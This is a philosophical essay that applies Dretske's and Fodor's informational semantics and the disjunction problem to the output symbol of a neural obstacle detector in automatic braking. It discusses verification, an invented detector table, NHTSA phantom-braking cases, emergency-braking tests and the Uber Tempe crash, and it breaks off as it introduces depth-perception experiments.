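# Informational Semantics and the Disjunction Problem for Neural Detector Outputs

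## A detector symbol and what a verifier does with it

Informational semantics is a family of philosophical theories on which a symbol's content, or what it represents as being the case, comes from causal or statistical dependence. Roughly, a symbol is about dogs because dogs cause it. The American philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed the best-known versions in the 1980s, mainly to explain how thoughts can be about things. The theories also seem to apply to something much simpler, the yes-or-no output of a neural network that monitors a road.

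Suppose a tree casts a shadow across the lane ahead of a car with automatic braking. The car's detector network outputs "yes", so the software sets the variable "obstacle_ahead" to true and the car brakes, although nothing is in the way. The car's makers had already used a verification tool to prove that the software brakes only when "obstacle_ahead" is true. The proof is correct, and the incident does not contradict it, because "true" here means that the variable's stored value is 1, as it was when the car braked.

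Whether "obstacle_ahead" was true in the ordinary sense depends on what it means. It was false if it means that an obstacle is ahead, but if it means that an obstacle or a shadow is ahead, it was true and the car's perception made no error. Hardly anyone would choose the second reading, but a theory on which a symbol means whatever triggers it has trouble ruling that reading out. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

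### From the road to a yes or no

Light reflected from an object on the road passes through a lens onto a sensor, which records it as a grid of pixel values. A neural network computes a score from the pixels, and a threshold turns the score into "yes" or "no". The detector fires when it outputs "yes". The output is a detector symbol when later software reads it as a fact about the scene.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as a loop of four equations. The state of the car and its surroundings at time t is x(t). The sensor produces an observation y(t) = g(x(t), v(t)), where v(t) is noise. Perception produces z(t) = h(y(t)), which is either 0 or 1. The controller issues a command u(t) = c(z(t)), and the physics of the car gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). Because z is the controller's only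 input, the controller issues the same command for a crate and a shadow when both lead to z = 1, even though they are different states x and usually produce different pixels y.

Engineers choose the threshold, since nothing in the world determines its value. Under one requirement in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), if the network detects a pedestrian with a probability above 0.8, the probability must stay at 0.7 or more for the next second. A lower threshold makes a detector fire more readily, which tends to reduce misses (failing to fire when an obstacle is present) and increase false alarms (firing when none is present).

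### What the verifier checks

Formal verification checks a statement in formal logic against a formal description of a system. In model checking, a widely used form of verification, a program searches every possible run of a model for one that breaks the statement. The statement about the braking car is □(brake → obstacle_ahead), where □ means "at every moment", so it holds if obstacle_ahead is true whenever the brake is on.

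In a very small model, the control program reads the symbol in each cycle and sets the brake to the same value. The symbol may be 0 or 1 in any cycle, so the model has two reachable states, one with symbol and brake both at 0 and one with both at 1. Neither state has the brake on and the symbol off, so the statement holds. "obstacle_ahead" enters this argument as an atomic proposition, a label that some states of the model carry and others lack. Logicians call such a proposition uninterpreted because no step of the proof depends on what it is about. The proof would still hold if the proposition were renamed "p" or "kettle_boiling".

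Some verification methods are designed to work this way. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) replace the claim that nothing bad ever happens with the claim that the decision-making program never believes that something bad happens, where its beliefs are entries in its store of information. Their model checker feeds the program every possible combination of incoming perceptions, so the result holds whatever the sensors report, without a model of the real world. The limitation is that the guarantees are, in their words, "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

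Other verifiers write specifications about the actual state of the world. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that atomic propositions in the classical temporal logics are conditions on true states, such as a position or a speed, and that a system that works from camera images often has no such variable until someone adds a detector to supply it. Cleaveland and colleagues require the car's actual distance from the obstacle to always stay above five metres. Their controller does not brake without a detection, so they also need a model of how often the detector fires at each distance. Every run in their case study has a stationary obstacle on the road, so misses can occur but false alarms cannot.

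Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, distinguish the two levels in one example. Their specification requires a car to stop beside a pavement if and only if a pedestrian is really there, but their controller treats the reported label as ground truth. They observe that proofs of a controller's correctness usually assume perfect perception, which most real systems do not have. For "obstacle_ahead", the corresponding premise is a bridge assumption that links the truth of the symbol to the state of the road, and the verifier does not prove it.

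### Content, truth and error

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that carries content, from the content itself. In an adding machine, Egan's example, some physical states cause others, and a separate mapping, the interpretation, pairs those states with numbers, so that the states paired with 2 and 3 lead to the state paired with 5. Only the physical states do any causing. In the car, the vehicle is a bit in memory, which applies the brakes regardless of what it means. The proof about the two-state model concerned vehicles in this sense.

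A symbol with content has a truth condition, the state of affairs that must obtain for the symbol to be true. Whether the symbol is true therefore depends on both its content and the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Its truth depends on the weather, but also on its being a belief about sunshine, since a belief that today is hot might have a different truth value on the same day. Similarly, an inspector who examined the entire lane under the tree would still need to know the content of "obstacle_ahead" to tell whether it was true there.

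A symbol misrepresents when it occurs and its content is false. Whether a firing is a false alarm, as defined above, depends only on whether an obstacle is present. The firing at the shadow was therefore a false alarm on any theory of content, but it was a misrepresentation only if the symbol's content excludes shadows. A miss is not a misrepresentation, because the symbol does not occur, unless one treats the "no" output as a second symbol with its own content.

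Engineers often use "representation" in a weaker sense. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), the word usually refers in machine learning to an internal encoding that a model can operate on, with no need to explain what fixes its content. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows a problem with counting any internal state that statistically depends on something as a representation. It compares a person with normal sight to a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The second person reaches left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But both people's internal states carry the same amount of information about the scene, so information alone gives no ground for calling either of them wrong.

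### Smoke, bus bells and road signs

The later theories take for granted a distinction that Grice (1957) drew in *Meaning* between natural and nonnatural meaning. A person who says "Those spots meant measles" cannot go on to say that the patient did not have measles. Grice called this kind of meaning natural. A person who says that three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full can add that it is not full and that the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called this kind nonnatural. Natural meaning leaves no room for falsehood, and smoke is the usual example. If smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire, then wherever there is smoke there was fire, and smoke without fire would show only that smoke did not mean fire there after all.

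A detector's firing is caused by whatever is in front of the camera, as smoke is caused by fire. But the firing can be false only if it means something in the way the bell does. Dretske, Fodor and their successors tried to explain how dependence like that of smoke on fire could give rise to content that can be false.

They also wanted to do it without the conductor. The bell, the percent sign and the red octagon of a stop sign mean what they do because people have agreed on a code. Meaning assigned in this way is derived. Grice thought it unnatural to say that anybody in particular meant something by a traffic light's change to red, but he thought somebody's intentions were still involved in some way. Thoughts seem to be different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, people could think about percentages before any society had settled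 on a sign for them. Such meaning is underived, or "original", a term that 1000-Word Philosophy (2014), a collection of short introductory essays, credits to John Searle.

It is unclear whether "obstacle_ahead" stands for something only derivatively, through the people who program and read it. Some philosophers hold that this is true of all computers and their symbols, and a programmer did choose the name. But the network would respond to the same scenes if the programmer had called the variable "x7", and any dependence of the output on the road would be the same under any name.

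The main reason to want a theory that uses no semantic notions is to avoid circularity. Grice explained what a speaker means by an utterance in terms of the speaker's intention to produce an effect in an audience that recognises the intention. But an intention is itself about something, so this explains one case of aboutness by appeal to another. Fodor held that aboutness would never appear alongside charm and spin on the physicists' final list of basic properties, and concluded that if it is real, it must consist in something that is not semantic. Philosophers call a theory that meets this requirement naturalistic. According to Egan, such a theory must give at least a sufficient condition for a state to have a particular content, without mentioning meaning or aboutness.

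An engineer might want such a theory for a more practical reason. If content depended only on facts of that kind, someone could in principle use measurement to determine what a detector symbol means, without relying on what its makers hoped it would mean.

The causal theories were developed to explain thoughts, which a braking system does not have. But philosophers have already applied much the same ideas to simpler signals, such as toad mating calls and vervet monkey alarm cries, so it is not far-fetched to try them on a detector.

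### The worked detector

The detector in the table below and all its numbers are invented. It monitors the road ahead and produces one output per encounter, where an encounter is a single object, shadow or stretch of empty road.

| On the road | Encounters | Fires | Does not fire | Share that fires |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Solid obstacle | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| – of these, in daylight | 800 | 790 | 10 | 98.75% |
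| – of these, at dusk | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Dark shadow | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Drifting plastic bag | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Clear road | 7,800 | 0 | 7,800 | 0% |
| All encounters | 10,000 | 1,270 | 8,730 | 12.7% |

Of the 1,270 firings, 950 come from obstacles and 320, about a quarter, are false alarms. The detector misses 50 obstacles, 40 of them at dusk, although only a fifth of all the obstacles appear at dusk. It never fires at a clear road.

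Real systems are more complicated than the worked detector. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one in which a tracker behind the detector keeps a record of objects from earlier frames. The tracker loses an object only after nine misses in a row, and five further misses then lead to a crash with a stopped car. The worked detector has no tracker, and its 50 misses are not 50 collisions. The table also records only frequencies, not why a fifth of the shadows set the detector off or what the detector would do on a road where obstacles never appeared.

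Engineers usually report such results as a confusion matrix, which Badithela and colleagues define as the share of each true class that receives each label. With "obstacle" and "no obstacle" as the two classes, the detector in the worked example labels 95% of obstacles correctly and wrongly labels 320 of the other 9,000 encounters, or 3.6%, as obstacles. The 3.6% figure requires someone to class bags and shadows with the clear road. If the class to be detected were "obstacle, shadow or bag", none of the detector's firings in the same 10,000 encounters would be wrong.

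## Dretske's theory of information and the argument for a disjunctive meaning

Dretske's theory of information leads directly to that wider class. He first presented the theory in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and restated it for psychologists and other cognitive scientists in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983).

Dretske's theory borrows from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s, which measures amounts of information. A throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely outcomes to one, so it generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. Engineers mostly want averages of such amounts, because they are designing a channel rather than reading one message. Dretske wanted to know what a receiver can learn from a single signal, which can't be averaged in the way that amounts can. For example, there is no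 average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married. He kept one part of Shannon's theory, the probability of a state of the world given a signal.

### What a firing carries

A signal r carries the information that s is F, according to Dretske, when two conditions hold:

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

For the detector, r is a firing, s is the stretch of road ahead, and F is some state of that stretch, such as having an obstacle. The letter k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The second condition excludes anything the receiver could have been sure of without the signal. In one of Dretske's examples, a fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left only if the probability of that, given the gauge's reading, is 1.

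I assume for now that the receiver knows nothing in advance, and I treat the frequencies in the table as probabilities. Given a firing, the probability of an obstacle is then 950/1,270, or about 0.75, and the probability of an obstacle or a shadow is about 0.91. Because both are below 1, a firing does not carry the information that an obstacle is ahead, or even that an obstacle or a shadow is ahead. It does carry the information that an obstacle, a shadow or a bag is ahead, which has a probability of 1 given a firing and only 0.22 without one.

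### Why the probability has to be 1

This is a harsh standard for a detector that is right three times out of four, and Dretske gave three reasons for it.

One problem with a threshold below 1 is that a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F (probability 0.91) and the information that s is G (also 0.91) but not the information that s is both, because the probability of both might be lower than 0.9. The same problem arises for the worked detector at a threshold of 0.8. Given a firing, the probability that the thing ahead is not a shadow is 0.84, and the probability that it is not a bag is 0.91, but the probability that it is neither is only 0.75. A firing would therefore carry the first two pieces of information but not the third.

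Another reason to set the threshold at 1 is that Dretske's xerox principle fails below it. The principle says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, if the car's brake lights come on only when the detector fires, the lights carry the information that an obstacle, a shadow or a bag is ahead of the car. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and the probabilities of B given C and of A given B are both 0.91. Each link passes the threshold, but if their errors are independent and never cancel out, the probability of A given C is only about 0.83, so C does not carry the information that A.

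Dretske also wanted information to be what a person needs in order to know something. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94. No other probability below 1 is an obviously better threshold. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, ask why anyone should set the threshold at 0.95 and not at 0.949.

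By Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that s is F only if s is F, so information cannot be false. He compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. So the firing at the tree's shadow did not carry false information that an obstacle was ahead. If the car had the detector in the worked example, none of the detector's firings carried the information that an obstacle was ahead. Like Grice's natural meaning, the kind that smoke has when it means fire, information cannot be false. Dretske therefore needed something more to explain error.

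The probabilities must also rest on some lawful dependence. A telephone's ringing carries the information that someone has dialled its number. If a second telephone always happened to ring at the same moments, its ringing would carry no information about the first caller, however long the coincidence lasted. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because it would have given the same reading whatever the other room's temperature.

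A perfect test record is therefore not enough to establish what information a firing carries. Suppose every plastic bag in the 10,000 encounters was white, so that every firing came from an obstacle, a shadow or a white bag. If a black bag would also have set off the detector, a firing does not carry the information that one of those three things is ahead. Similarly, a firing carries the information that something is there only if the optics and the network keep the detector from firing on an empty road. It would not suffice for the detector to have stayed silent by chance on all 7,800 stretches of clear road.

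In *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Scarantino finds a second definition in Dretske's book that includes this idea. Under that definition, r carries the information that s is F when a law of nature or logic guarantees that s is F whenever r occurs. By 1988 Dretske required only some condition, lawful or not, that explains why the correlation persists. This weaker definition suits a detector better, since there are hardly any laws of nature about one company's trained network.

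### What the receiver knows and what could happen

Dretske illustrated k with chess. In his example, a player learns that the opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If the player already knows that pieces occupy all but one of the other squares the knight could have moved to, learning this carries the information that the knight is on the remaining square. A player without that knowledge learns only that the knight is not on the first square.

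A car might have a laser rangefinder as well as a camera. If the rangefinder has already ruled out a shadow, then for the car's software the detector's firing carries the information that an obstacle or a bag is ahead. An engineer who later reads the detector's log without the rangefinder data learns from the same firing only that an obstacle, a shadow or a bag was ahead.

Critics objected that including k, the receiver's prior knowledge, makes the theory circular, because Dretske hoped to explain knowledge in terms of information. He replied that k can be removed by applying the definition again to each piece of prior knowledge, until we reach information that depends on no prior knowledge. Scarantino knows of no one who has worked this out in detail.

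The information a signal carries also depends on what could happen, whether or not anyone knows it. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, or a prankster could tamper with its leads. If every such possibility counted, no instrument would carry any information, just as no refrigerator would be empty if air molecules counted as contents. Dretske used the term "channel conditions" for the stable background against which a signal varies, and he set the probability of departures from them at 0. Epistemologists call these excluded possibilities irrelevant alternatives. For the detector, they might include a cracked lens or somebody projecting films onto the road.

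The same network can therefore carry different information in different places. In an evenly lit tunnel where shadows never occur, a shadow is not a relevant alternative. Taking shadows out of the table, and then bags as well, gives these results:

| Where the network runs | Firings | Probability of an obstacle, given a firing | Narrowest information a firing carries |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Open road | 1,270 | 0.75 | Obstacle, shadow or bag |
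| Tunnel without shadows | 1,070 | 0.89 | Obstacle or bag |
| Tunnel without shadows or bags | 950 | 1 | Obstacle |

The network is identical in all three rows, down to the last weight.

One might try to make the symbol mean "obstacle" on the open road by treating the absence of shadows as a channel condition there too. Dretske's example of twins counts against this. A person who sees Jimmy come through the door does not know that it is Jimmy if it could be his twin brother Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. Shadows make up a tenth of the encounters in the table, so they are a much more serious possibility than Johnny's arrival. Dretske did admit "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what people treat as stable. A reflection that fools the camera once in ten million encounters might or might not count as a relevant alternative, and the information a firing carries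 would then depend partly on that choice.

### Information without certainty

In *Probability and information*, a commentary printed with Dretske's 1983 article, Suppes objected that hardly any real instrument meets Dretske's demand for certainty. A reviewer had illustrated Dretske's definition with a Geiger counter, whose click carries the information that an alpha ray was emitted if the probability of emission, given the click, is 1. Suppes called the example artificial. Physicists expect some false alarms and misses from any counter, and he thought it would be absurd to conclude that counting experiments convey no information. He also did not think malfunction could explain all such errors. Since the eighteenth century, scientists have had a theory of errors whose causes nobody can identify, and they expect these errors to persist whatever anyone does.

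Suppes also answered two of Dretske's three reasons. He accepted that a signal can support two claims well and their conjunction less well, since people are often warier of a conclusion that rests on several uncertain premises. As for the xerox principle, he thought information decays as people copy it, and that they expect and allow for this.

He seems right about the everyday notion of information, since a 75% chance of an obstacle is worth braking for. But it is harder to get a meaning that can be false from uncertain information. Scarantino notes that, for Dretske, a signal that makes a state of affairs 80% likely carries the information that this state probably obtains. On that approach, a firing of the detector would carry the information that there is probably an obstacle ahead. But an obstacle is probable given any firing, including one at a shadow, so the firing at the shadow would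 still not be false.

Scarantino's theory goes further than Suppes's objection. Scarantino calls the difficulty the Stringency Problem and argues that channel conditions do not solve it. We can ignore the chance that a doorbell has a broken wire, but children ring doorbells and run away often enough to keep the probability of a visitor below 1 when the bell rings. Shadows on a road pose a similar problem.

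The alternative is to replace Dretske's yes-or-no question with two quantities, both relative to a set of background data d. One is the probability of a state of affairs given the signal and d, which Scarantino calls its overall support. The other is how far the signal has changed that probability, measured as log₂ of the new probability divided by the old one. A signal carries information about a state whenever it changes the state's probability at all, and its full informational content is the list of both quantities for every possible state. With the table as background data, the content of a firing is as follows:

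| State of the road | Probability before | Probability given a firing | Change in bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solid obstacle | 0.10 | 0.75 | +2.90 |
| Dark shadow | 0.10 | 0.16 | +0.66 |
| Drifting plastic bag | 0.02 | 0.09 | +2.24 |
| Clear road | 0.78 | 0 | −∞ |

This list is a better guide to what we can learn from a firing than "obstacle, shadow or bag", which Scarantino would consider much poorer because it omits the probabilities. A program that weighed the disadvantages of braking against the harm of a collision would use the whole list. But the list does not give a single condition under which the firing is true. A firing raises the probability of a bag nearly as steeply as that of an obstacle, and nothing in the theory makes the symbol about one rather than the other. Scarantino does not claim that the theory does this. It concerns natural information and leaves open how representations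 that can be false develop from it.

### The narrowest information

Even a signal that meets Dretske's standard carries too much information for all of it to be the signal's meaning. If something is certainly a square, it is also certainly a rectangle, and certainly a circle or a square. Adams explains in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* that a signal that carries the information that s is F always also carries the information that s is F or G. Dretske described the weaker information as nested in the stronger.

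Dretske needed a rule for deciding which piece of the information a state carries is its semantic content. As Cummins states the rule in *Covariance II*, the content is the piece that is not nested in any other information the state carries, that is, the most specific piece.

The rule is connected to Dretske's view that a system must lose information to recognise anything, because a system that passed on everything it received would not be treating different crates as the same kind of thing. The car's camera image of a crate carries information about the crate's size, colour and position, all of which is lost in the detector's firing. The detector's output has only two states that matter, like the dashboard oil-pressure light used as an example in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*.

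In the tunnel without shadows or bags, a firing carries both "obstacle" and "obstacle or shadow", but the second is nested in the first, so the rule gives the ordinary answer that the symbol means an obstacle is ahead. On the open road, the most specific information is a disjunction, at least among the kinds of thing that the table lists. A finer description might narrow it, since the 200 shadows that set the detector off presumably differed from the 800 that did not, but some shadows would still fit that description.

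Lowering the threshold, as Suppes might allow, does not help much. At 0.7, the most specific information is "obstacle", and the 320 other firings come out false, as most people would want. At 0.8, "obstacle" drops out, leaving "obstacle or bag" (0.84) and "obstacle or shadow" (0.91). Neither is nested in the other, so the rule gives no single answer. At 0.95, only "obstacle, shadow or bag" is left. The symbol's meaning would depend on a threshold that nobody has a good reason to choose, and also on the weather, since a sunnier month with more shadows could push the probability of an obstacle below 0.7.

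### The argument in steps

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, turned this kind of result into a general problem for causal theories of content. The title refers to the University of Wisconsin, where Dretske and Dennis Stampe, another early causal theorist, had developed such theories. Fodor thought that some such theory was the best hope of explaining how thoughts can be about things. His paper made the problem famous, although Roche and Sober point out that Dretske had already discussed its essence in 1983 without naming it. For the worked detector, the argument runs as follows.

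1. A symbol means the condition with which its occurrences covary best.
2. Everything that lawfully causes the symbol to occur counts towards this covariance on equal terms.
3. Obstacles cause the detector to fire, and so do some shadows and some plastic bags.
4. Firings therefore covary better with "obstacle, shadow or bag" than with "obstacle". Given a firing, the probabilities are 1 and 0.75.
5. So "obstacle_ahead" means that an obstacle, a shadow or a bag is ahead.
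6. A firing misrepresents the road only if what the symbol means is not the case.
7. So the firings at shadows and bags do not misrepresent the road.
8. The same reasoning applies to anything else that makes the detector fire, so no firing ever misrepresents the road.

None of the 320 false alarms in the table would then be a false report. (The 880 shadows and bags that the detector ignored would become misses instead.)

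Fodor called the idea behind the first premise a kind of "principle of charity", and he had evidence that Dretske accepted it. Dretske had discussed a planet with both water and a different liquid, XYZ, where someone learns the concept of water entirely from samples of XYZ. Dretske held that this person's concept applies to both liquids, since water would also have triggered it if the person had come across any. Merely possible causes therefore count too, so an object that appeared in none of the 10,000 encounters belongs in the disjunction if it would have set off the detector.

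Only a fifth of shadows make the detector fire, so one might reply that they are too unreliable a cause to count. Cummins rejects a similar reply because one can always describe the circumstances in more detail until the cause becomes reliable. If a tree's shadow set off the detector with the sun at a certain height and the camera at a certain distance, it would do so again under exactly the same conditions. Some errors are also systematic, as when a person mistakes every shrew for a mouse.

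The argument does not depend on the numbers in the table either. Roche and Sober propose a deliberately easy test for theories that rely on probabilities. Two conditions, X and Y, cannot both hold, and the symbol sometimes occurs with each. A theory passes if it makes the symbol mean X alone in at least one possible case of this kind. A theory on which a symbol means X only if P(X | symbol) = 1 can never pass, because Y excludes X and P(Y | symbol) > 0, so P(X | symbol) ≤ 1 − P(Y | symbol) < 1.

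The objection to the argument for a disjunctive meaning is that the same reasoning applies to every symbol and every belief, so nobody could mistake a fox for a dog. A single symbol whose meaning is never false would not be absurd. Roche and Sober allow that some beliefs may be like this, and an engineer could accept a detector that reports obstacles, shadows and bags without error.

The problem is also slightly broader than the problem of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of someone who thinks of dogs on hearing the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" The question causes a thought about dogs but no false belief, and a causal theorist still has to explain why the thought is not about the question. The same difficulty arises when a technician tests the detector with a stored picture of a crate. The detector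 fires and nobody has made a mistake, but the symbol presumably does not mean "obstacle, shadow, bag or test picture".

### Two symbols with the same causes

A theory that never allowed disjunctive meanings would also be wrong. In a 1987 passage that Roche and Sober quote, Fodor asked causal theorists to allow for two cases in which A and B both cause a symbol. In the first, the symbol means "A or B". In the second, it means only A, and the occurrences that B causes are false.

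A second company could install the same network in a car that turns on its headlights whenever something solid, dark or drifting appears on the road ahead. Its engineers would call the output "lights_needed" and count a firing at a shadow as a success. The two detectors would have identical tables, and any probability one could calculate would be the same for both. Yet it is natural to say that a firing at a shadow is false in the braking car and true in the headlight car. If that is right, a theory based only on what makes the network fire, and how often, cannot give the correct meaning in both cars.

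A meaning can cover different causes without being disjunctive in any objectionable way. "Obstacle", for example, could be written out as a list that includes crates, parked cars and deer. The difficulty is explaining why the list should include deer but not shadows.

Philosophers have objected to different steps of the argument. Several reject the second premise, that all causes count equally. In 1981 Dretske proposed that only the causes at work while a symbol is being learned fix its content. Stampe restricted the relevant causes to those that operate under normal conditions, and Fodor later excluded any cause whose effect on the symbol depends on another cause's effect, but not the reverse.

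Other philosophers reject the first premise. Some keep the probabilities but measure the fit differently, for instance by how often each condition makes the detector fire. "Obstacle" (95%) fits better than the disjunction (58%) by that measure. Others hold that content comes from a symbol's function, from its designers or from how other parts of the system use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no way of picking out the right causes is generally accepted, and the recurring worry is that each one relies on the notion of meaning at some point.

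One can also accept the conclusion. Fodor came close to doing so in 1984, when he suggested that there is a sense in which false belief is not possible.

That leaves the third premise, that shadows and bags make the detector fire. This is stipulated for the detector in the worked example, but for a real detector it is an empirical claim that engineers can test.

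## What makes obstacle detectors fire

The argument applies to real cars only if things other than obstacles set off their detectors repeatedly, for reasons that would recur in similar conditions. A single freak reflection might not be enough, since Dretske could treat it as a departure from the channel conditions. Carmakers rarely publish their detectors' outputs, so most of the public evidence is about braking and only indirectly about the symbol.

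### Braking on an empty road

In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, began investigating complaints that Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars had braked for no reason, which drivers call "phantom braking". The opening notice, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), listed 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 cars. By May, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla for information, it had 758 reports (NHTSA, 2022). The case covered 695,000 cars by the time the agency closed it on 29 June 2026. The closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), listed 1,182 complaints to the agency and about 25,900 reports in total, most of them from Tesla.

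In a typical complaint, a car traveling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead that could explain it. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions. Many complaints described fast roads in sunny weather with shadows on the road, much like the scene under the tree.

This is weak evidence that shadows were the cause, and NHTSA does not conclude that they were. People use cruise control mainly on fast roads, which often have shadows on sunny days, so shadows would appear in many complaints even if they had no effect on the software. To test for an effect, one would need to know how often the same cars drove over shadows without slowing, which corresponds to the 800 shadows that the detector in the worked example ignored. The complaints also concern cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance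 packages, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which the agency distinguishes from automatic emergency braking. Cruise control can slow a car for reasons unrelated to obstacles, such as a wrong speed limit.

The timing of a change in sensors is more informative. In mid-2021 Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and some of the behaviour in its complaint and field data coincided with that change. This is roughly what we would expect if shadows were partly responsible, because a shadow does not reflect radar. Radar, like the laser rangefinder in the earlier example, can rule out a possibility that the camera cannot.

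Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected deceleration. Incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity may explain part of the pattern, since complaints had tended to arrive around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. But if the updates helped, some scenes that used to trigger braking no longer did. On Dretske's rule that a symbol means the most specific thing it carries information about, the updates could then have changed what a car's symbols meant.

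NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

### Steel plates and parked cars

Test tracks provide more direct evidence. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which created the US standard for automatic emergency braking, includes two tests that a car passes by not braking. The agency chose them partly because it had seen evidence of false activations in the situations both tests recreate.

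eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the official online text, describes how to run them. In one test, a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over holes is flat on the road in the car's path. It is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, the car drives between two stationary dummy cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart. The car approaches at 80 km/h in daylight. Testers run each test both without touching the brake pedal and with manual braking that begins 1.1 seconds before the car would arrive, when it is about 24 metres away. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration that manual braking would produce.

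Neither test involves a shadow or a bag, so a car could pass both and still brake for tree shadows. The road must be dry, and nothing may hang over the car's path. Apart from the test's own equipment, no vehicle or stationary object may be within 7.4 metres of either side of the path, which removes many sources of shadow found on ordinary roads. Testers may not drive directly towards or away from a low sun, because NHTSA found that low-angle sunlight can cause sensor anomalies and make results hard to repeat.

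NHTSA acknowledges that its two tests are "by no means comprehensive" and calls them a baseline. Volkswagen thought the tests had no comparable real-world relevance and wanted the agency to drop them, while another commenter asked for a third test at a railway crossing. NHTSA kept both tests and did not add any others.

The tests also measure braking rather than detection. The steel plate could cause the detector to output its symbol every time, and the car would still pass if later software ignored the symbol or braked gently.

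Carmakers' practice is better evidence that false alarms are common. From the comments it received, NHTSA concluded that manufacturers limit false positives mainly by detuning their systems at higher speeds, which makes them less ready to brake. Manufacturers would have little reason to do this if hardly anything but obstacles set the systems off. Several companies warned that a requirement to avoid all contact at high speed would lead to more unnecessary braking. Honda and Bosch explained that current sensors have difficulty making out objects far enough ahead both to avoid contact and to limit false positives. Speed worsens the trade-off between misses and false alarms described earlier, because the system has to classify objects from further away, when a crate and a dark patch each cover only a few pixels.

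On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to delay the standard for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests on 2025 models showed that current systems still have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

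### False alarms and the Tempe crash

Engineers can also leave a detector unchanged and make the car slower to act on its output. Uber's self-driving division had done this when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

According to the crash report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car had a lidar (a laser scanner) with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars with ranges of up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras. Its software used these sensors to detect, classify and track objects, and adjusted the car's route to avoid them. The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted collision-avoidance system, which was designed to switch off during Uber's tests.

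The software detected Herzberg but kept changing its label for her. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that it could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and that its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software disregarded her tracked history when predicting where she would go next, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

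A feature called action suppression then held back any planned braking for one second while the system alerted the human driver to take over. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had added it to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The unstable labels had used up most of the available time, and action suppression used up one second of the 1.2 seconds left. The driver began to brake after the impact.

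Uber's one-second delay suggests that its software often planned emergency manoeuvres when nothing was in the way, since engineers would not normally build in a delay to deal with a very rare problem. We cannot tell from the delay which objects or shadows were responsible. Because it came after detection, it affected how the car responded to a hazard but not what caused the software to register one.

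The labels bear on the disjunction problem in another way. A single symbol meaning "pedestrian, vehicle or bicycle" would have been true of Herzberg the whole time, while the narrower labels could not all have been right. The disjunction would also have been more useful for braking, because a car should avoid all three.

### What the networks respond to

Experiments that change one feature of a scene at a time can show which feature a network responds to, which records of crashes and complaints seldom do. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) examined four published networks that estimate distance from a single camera image.

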